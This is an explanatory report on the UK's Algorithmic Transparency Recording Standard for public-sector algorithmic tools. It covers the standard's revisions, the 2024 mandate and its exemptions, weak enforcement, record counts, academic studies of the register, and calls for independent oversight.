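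The new performance field is compulsory and covers measures of accuracy and any biases the team has found. If it had existed in June 2022, the QCovid team would have had to address the tool's accuracy. Merging the risk fields also tightened the standard. Under v1.1 a body could simply name a risk, but in the single field in v2.1 it is asked to describe each risk and what staff have done about it.

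Version 2.1 loosened a few requirements. A body that could not feasibly list every variable in a dataset could disclose only the most important, such as protected characteristics, likely proxies for them and the variables with the most effect on the model. The supplier's name and role became formally optional because v2.1 starts with a question about whether a supplier was involved. The October 2022 draft, *Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2022), included an instruction for bodies that answered yes to complete the remaining supplier fields, but the final schema omits it.

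The most surprising change is that "appeals and review" went from required to optional. The CDEI's blog post on the revision does not mention it. The reason may lie in the pilots, where both the ICO and West Midlands Police replied that their tools made no decision anyone could appeal. But v2.1 also added the words "where applicable", which would have covered those cases even if the field had stayed required. It treats staff training this way, as a required field that a body answers "if applicable". With appeals optional, a body whose tool helps decide benefit claims could leave out how to challenge the result and still meet the schema's requirements.

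CDDO and the CDEI addressed who should publish, when and in how much detail mainly through guidance. According to Zilka and colleagues, the guidance explained which tools were in scope, how much detail each field needed and when security, intellectual property or the risk of gaming justified not publishing. It encouraged teams to start writing during development but expected publication only once they piloted or deployed the tool. Under that rule, the two forces would not have had to publish anything about DARAT in October 2022, although some police interviewees had wanted early public feedback. The researchers' list of changes includes neither a Standard-Lite nor a non-public version.

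### The relaunch

On 10 October 2022, CDDO and the CDEI put the draft and its guidance on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. Anyone could comment, and the units promised a change log and a review every six months. They made at least one correction before the final version. The draft had made it optional for bodies to name their datasets, but the final version requires it.

The UK government published the guidance on GOV.UK on 5 January 2023. UKAuthority's *CDDO and CDEI update algorithmic transparency standard* covered the revision the next day under its new name, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The added word "Recording" suits the template, which standardises what a body writes down about a tool and is not a test of whether the tool is acceptable. IAPP's *UK CDDO, CDEI create Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* noted that CDDO and CDEI also put the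 standard, the guidance and the published records in one online hub.

In June 2022 the units were seeking an endorsement from the Data Standards Authority, which promotes common data standards across government, as one way to increase uptake. The authority's undated catalogue entry, the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard*, lists the standard's status as "Endorsed", although the entry's title mistakenly uses "Reporting" instead of "Recording" in the new name.

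## Have public bodies used the standard, and what do their records reveal?

Public bodies made little use of the standard until the government required it. In May 2025, the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. The other six match the number produced by the pilots, so the voluntary scheme apparently gained no records between October 2022 and spring 2024. By July 2026 the repository held 133. The records show much about which tools exist, but each is the tool owner's own account, and nobody outside government verifies it.

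### How the requirement came in

On 6 February 2024, the Conservative government announced that all central departments would have to use the standard, and that it intended to extend the requirement to the wider public sector over time. In the Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024), civil society groups, academics, lawyers and unions welcomed the announcement but urged ministers to write the requirement into a data protection bill then before Parliament.

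In March 2024 the UK government prepared for more records by launching a searchable repository, turning the template into a spreadsheet and inviting teams to join "cohorts", groups that would write their records in parallel over about nine weeks. It also regrouped the technical fields so that a team could describe a model and its datasets separately from the tool, which helps when several departments use the same commercial model for different purposes. Version 4, released in May 2025, has clearer prompts and separates the data that developers used to build a model from the data the tool handles in operation. GDS also adapted it to large language models and off-the-shelf products. The current form, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), has one sheet for Tier 1 and eight for Tier 2.

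The rollout began in March 2024, but the government did not publish its final rules on who had to record what until 17 December, in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). The first phase covered 16 ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority. The second covered the remaining departments and many arm's-length bodies, which departments fund or oversee but do not run day to day.

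Adoption was slow at first. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the GDS official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, explained in the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* that teams do not send in records just because it was agreed in a meeting. Her team first worked with departments' chief data officers to find the tools.

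### Which bodies and tools are covered

The policy applies to every ministerial and non-ministerial department, and to arm's-length bodies that provide public or frontline services or routinely deal with the public, such as HM Land Registry. It excludes arm's-length bodies with no such role, probably including the National Infrastructure Commission, and any body not subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

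Councils and police forces can publish records but do not have to. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in 2024 that the police are operationally independent of government, and that all chief constables had signed a covenant on AI that shares many of the standard's features. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own policies. These are large gaps, because councils and police forces make many of the decisions that affect people most directly.

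A body covered by the policy must publish a record for any tool that has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect, or that interacts directly with the public. The CDEI's 2020 proposal would have covered only algorithms with a significant influence on significant decisions. The 2024 test is broader and includes tools that only score or sort cases before an official looks at them.

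The same software may need a record for one use but not for another. A department that uses text recognition to digitise an archive doesn't need a record, but one that uses it to read paper application forms does, because the software might misread some applicants' handwriting and harm their chances. Facial recognition needs a record when it checks a passport applicant's identity, but not when it unlocks an official's phone.

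The policy also excludes most models that inform general policy, such as a forecast of demand for a service. It excludes civil servants' ad hoc use of assistants like Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings, too. This second exclusion is reasonable for meeting notes but may be hard to police, because an official could use the same assistant on somebody's case without the department ever identifying it as a tool that needs a record.

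As under the earlier guidance, a tool needs a record from the pilot stage onwards. When a public body retires a tool, it should mark the tool's record "Retired".

### What a body may withhold

The government based the exemptions on freedom of information law. It asks staff to imagine they have written a full internal record and received a request for it under that law. If they would release everything, they should publish everything. If they would redact some details, they should remove them or describe them more generally. If they would refuse to confirm that the tool exists, they should publish nothing. The government expects this last case to be rare.

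Two of the usual grounds for refusal should not apply: privacy, because a record describes a tool and not a person, and the cost of answering, because each tool needs only one record. The government also warned against using the commercial interests exemption broadly. In its view, companies that sell tools for use on the public should be comfortable with this level of openness, and public bodies should make this expectation clear when they invite bids.

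When a body withholds a whole field, the government recommends writing "EXEMPT" and the reason there. Readers can then see that details are missing, make a freedom of information request for them, and complain to the Information Commissioner if the body refuses.

### What happens to a body that does not publish?

In February 2026, Ian Murray, then a minister at DSIT, told Parliament that the standard was a policy mandate and not a legal requirement, but that the government enforced it through controls on digital spending (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). A team that requests a budget for a tool within scope has to commit to publishing a record before it receives the money.

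In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) concluded from the public documents that a body could deploy a tool without registering it and face no formal consequences.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The spending control secures a promise of a record before the tool is ready, but the record itself comes later, and Murray did not mention any penalty for breaking the promise. The control would presumably also miss tools already running that need no new money. So a department has some incentive to plan for a record, but little incentive, beyond internal pressure, to finish it or keep it accurate. Pi and colleagues cited a 2022 House of Lords report that concluded a reliable register would need regular reviews and a penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

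### How a record reaches GOV.UK

Each department names a single contact, who maps the tools within scope and oversees the records. For each tool, a lead then collects information from the technical team, the staff who use the tool and any supplier. Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament that suppliers have to provide enough information for a record. The UK government guidance instead advises staff to take a reluctant supplier through the questions and explain that the questions do not threaten its intellectual property. Writing the record takes about three to five hours once the lead has the information, though gathering it may take far longer.

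The lead then gets the record cleared, which may involve data ethics, legal and communications staff as well as senior leaders, and sends it to the GDS team that runs the standard. The team checks that the record is clear and complete, which may lead to changes, but does not assess the tool. If a department writes that its model is accurate and that officials review every case, GDS can ask for clearer wording but does not verify either claim.

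The field on appeals was optional in v2.1, a weakness that has been partly fixed in the guidance. A body with no appeals process is now expected to explain why. The field is compulsory where a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. This rule doesn't cover tools that advise a human official, however closely the official follows the advice.

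### How many records are there?

Several sources give dated counts of the records. Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025), a report on a conference about AI in government, gave one. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, gave another in April 2026. Das and Guha (2026) collected the British records for *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. The highest count comes from Tesseract's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an undated independent compilation.

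| Date | Records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 6 | The pilot records |
| April 2025 | 55 | Think Digital Partners |
| Early May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| 2025, listed under May | Over 70 | Government Digital Service |
| 2025 | Roughly 80 | Pi and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
| June–July 2026 | 133 | Das and Guha |
| Undated | 136 | Tesseract |

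In November 2025, Murray told Parliament that "over 36" records had been published, although GDS had counted 59 six months earlier. The GDS post from May also mentioned 26 recent records from central government and its arm's-length bodies and 10 from councils and devolved administrations. These add up to 36, so someone may have mistaken a partial count for the total.

The total number of records is a poor measure of compliance because it includes voluntary records as well as compulsory ones. Camden Council, for example, published a record for RentSense, which identifies tenants falling behind on rent so that staff can offer help. Pi and colleagues noted that DSIT registered a chatbot that answers its employees' human resources questions, although internal tools are generally out of scope.

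The records show how varied the tools are. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency uses one to decide which garages to visit to check their MOT tests, the annual vehicle inspections. Another lets the energy department pay rebates automatically to people who might never have applied for them. The Met Office published a record for the supercomputer behind its weather forecasts. About 10% of the tools that Pi and colleagues examined were rule-based classification systems, so the repository is not limited to newer kinds of AI. No single body dominates it. In Tesseract's compilation, DSIT and the Department for Work and Pensions had the most records, with six each.

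### The pledge for the end of 2025

The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March of that year. The Government Digital Service reports in its roadmap for digital government that the government kept this promise. This fits the counts reasonably well, since about 45 records appeared between the count by Pi and colleagues and April 2026. Only eight more had appeared by the summer, which suggests that the deadline made a difference.

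The pledge did not cover arm's-length bodies or tools that departments identified after March 2025. It also could not cover tools departments had overlooked, so a department that searched badly would have found it easier to meet. Neither the roadmap nor the OECD article gives the number of tools departments had found, so outsiders cannot compare it with the number of records.

GDS overstated the result when it wrote that it gave a "full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. Arm's-length bodies run many of the services people deal with, and GDS had only begun its campaign of tailored support for public bodies in July 2025.

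### What two studies found

Pi and colleagues compared the British standard with China's register, Beian. They read the public rules, guidance and templates for both, then analysed the published entries. By November 2025 the Chinese register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, and the UK had roughly 80 entries. The totals are not comparable because Beian covers companies that offer services to the public, while the British standard covers public bodies.

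The Chinese and British registers differ in who can see what. A Chinese company must file detailed technical information and a security assessment before it launches a service, and regulators can block the launch. The public sees only basic facts, such as the algorithm's name and purpose, in batches of downloadable documents. British readers can search the repository and open both tiers of a record, but no regulator has approved or verified the contents. Pi and colleagues did not try to judge which register works better, and acknowledged that they could not see how thoroughly Chinese regulators check the filings.

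Their most telling example was DARAT, the domestic abuse tool from the pilots. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police had promised to add impact assessments before deployment. As of 2025 the record still had none and did not reflect changes to the forces' plans. Pi and colleagues learned only from other sources that the project was on hold. Bodies are supposed to update a record after a substantive change, but they decide what counts as substantive and have no fixed deadline, whereas Chinese companies have ten working days. DARAT's is a voluntary police record, so it is weak evidence of how well departments maintain theirs, but it does show that a record can stay out of date and uncorrected for years.

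Das and Guha studied 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries, including 133 from the UK. They reduced the templates to 23 comparable fields and measured how often bodies had filled in the fields available to them. They also compared the British repository with 135 British entries in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European inventory, and confirmed only six matches. They may have missed some matches because the two lists use different names or describe tools at different levels, and the European list may include projects that the standard does not cover. Still, an overlap of under 5% is a good reason not to treat either list as complete.

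Das and Guha found that the British records that appeared in both lists were 100% complete and the others 99.6%, but their measure only shows whether a field has a value, not whether the answer is careful or vague. They also reported that only the American inventory had a field for appeals, and that only the American and Dutch ones had a field for risks, although the British template has both. They may have used the summary data attached to each record on GOV.UK instead of the full template, which would also help explain the near-perfect scores.

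### The government's study of trust

According to the Government Digital Service (GDS) roadmap, GDS carried out its own evaluation in March 2026, analysing published records to find out how well they increase public understanding of, and trust in, the government's use of algorithmic tools. The roadmap says the work gave GDS insights for future reporting, but includes no results, sample size or further description of the method.

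The description is puzzling, because GDS can learn from reading records whether they are clear, but not whether they have changed anyone's mind. It would have to question people who had read a record and ideally compare them with people who had not. Participants in the BritainThinks study expected to read very little of what public bodies published, so any direct effect on trust is probably small.

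An indirect effect is more plausible. Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data, a campaign group, told the Open Government Partnership that civil society organisations can use the records to find out where public bodies use algorithms and explain this to everyone else. He welcomed the standard but did not think it was enough to earn trust. In his view, politicians and officials also need to explain what they mean by "AI" and ask different communities what limits they want on its use.

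### Calls for an outside check

In September 2026, two reports called for stronger oversight than a publishing requirement can provide. According to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026), Open Rights Group wanted an independent authority to oversee AI, including in the public sector, with powers to require audits and block deployments. Eleven days later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often do not know when AI is being used in a way that affects their rights, and it counted public authorities among the users of AI. The committee also called for a new regulator.

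Publishing more records would do little to raise awareness without the notices that the BritainThinks participants wanted. The other problem is that nobody verifies what public bodies publish, which an auditor could address.

*Designing transparency for government AI* makes the case for the government's approach. It argues that secrecy had made several scandals over algorithms worse, and that public bodies can avoid some harm by sharing information early and working with civil society. It also argues that transparency has to be balanced against security, especially in an unstable world, and reports that DSIT was studying how to take cyber threats into account. The government was also considering recommendations from an international review of the standard.

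Concern about security is legitimate, particularly for fraud detection, but it is a weaker argument for withholding ordinary technical descriptions. The UK government guidance describes obscurity as a weak defence and says that if the information in a record is enough to endanger a tool, the tool very likely has vulnerabilities that need fixing anyway. Security concerns also don't rule out independent inspection, because an auditor can examine sensitive details in private.

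### Recording tools and tracking models

Ministers have often pointed to the standard when MPs or peers ask what AI the government uses. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, did so when asked which language models were in use. Murray did so on 13 February 2026, in an answer titled *Government Departments*, when asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems. Eleven days later, Murray acknowledged that no single compulsory system counted every AI tool in operation.

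In late 2026, in reply to written question 44419, a minister told Parliament that the government did not centrally track the use of AI models across departments. This can be true even though the standard is compulsory, because each record describes a tool in a particular use, and a model is only one component of that tool. The same language model might be used in a public chatbot that has a record and in an office assistant that does not need one. Departments could therefore publish every required record without the government knowing how widely it depended on a given model. It would need to know this if the model turned out to have a serious flaw. The Cabinet Office is planning a repository, which would help only if it covered models and included the internal uses that the standard leaves out.
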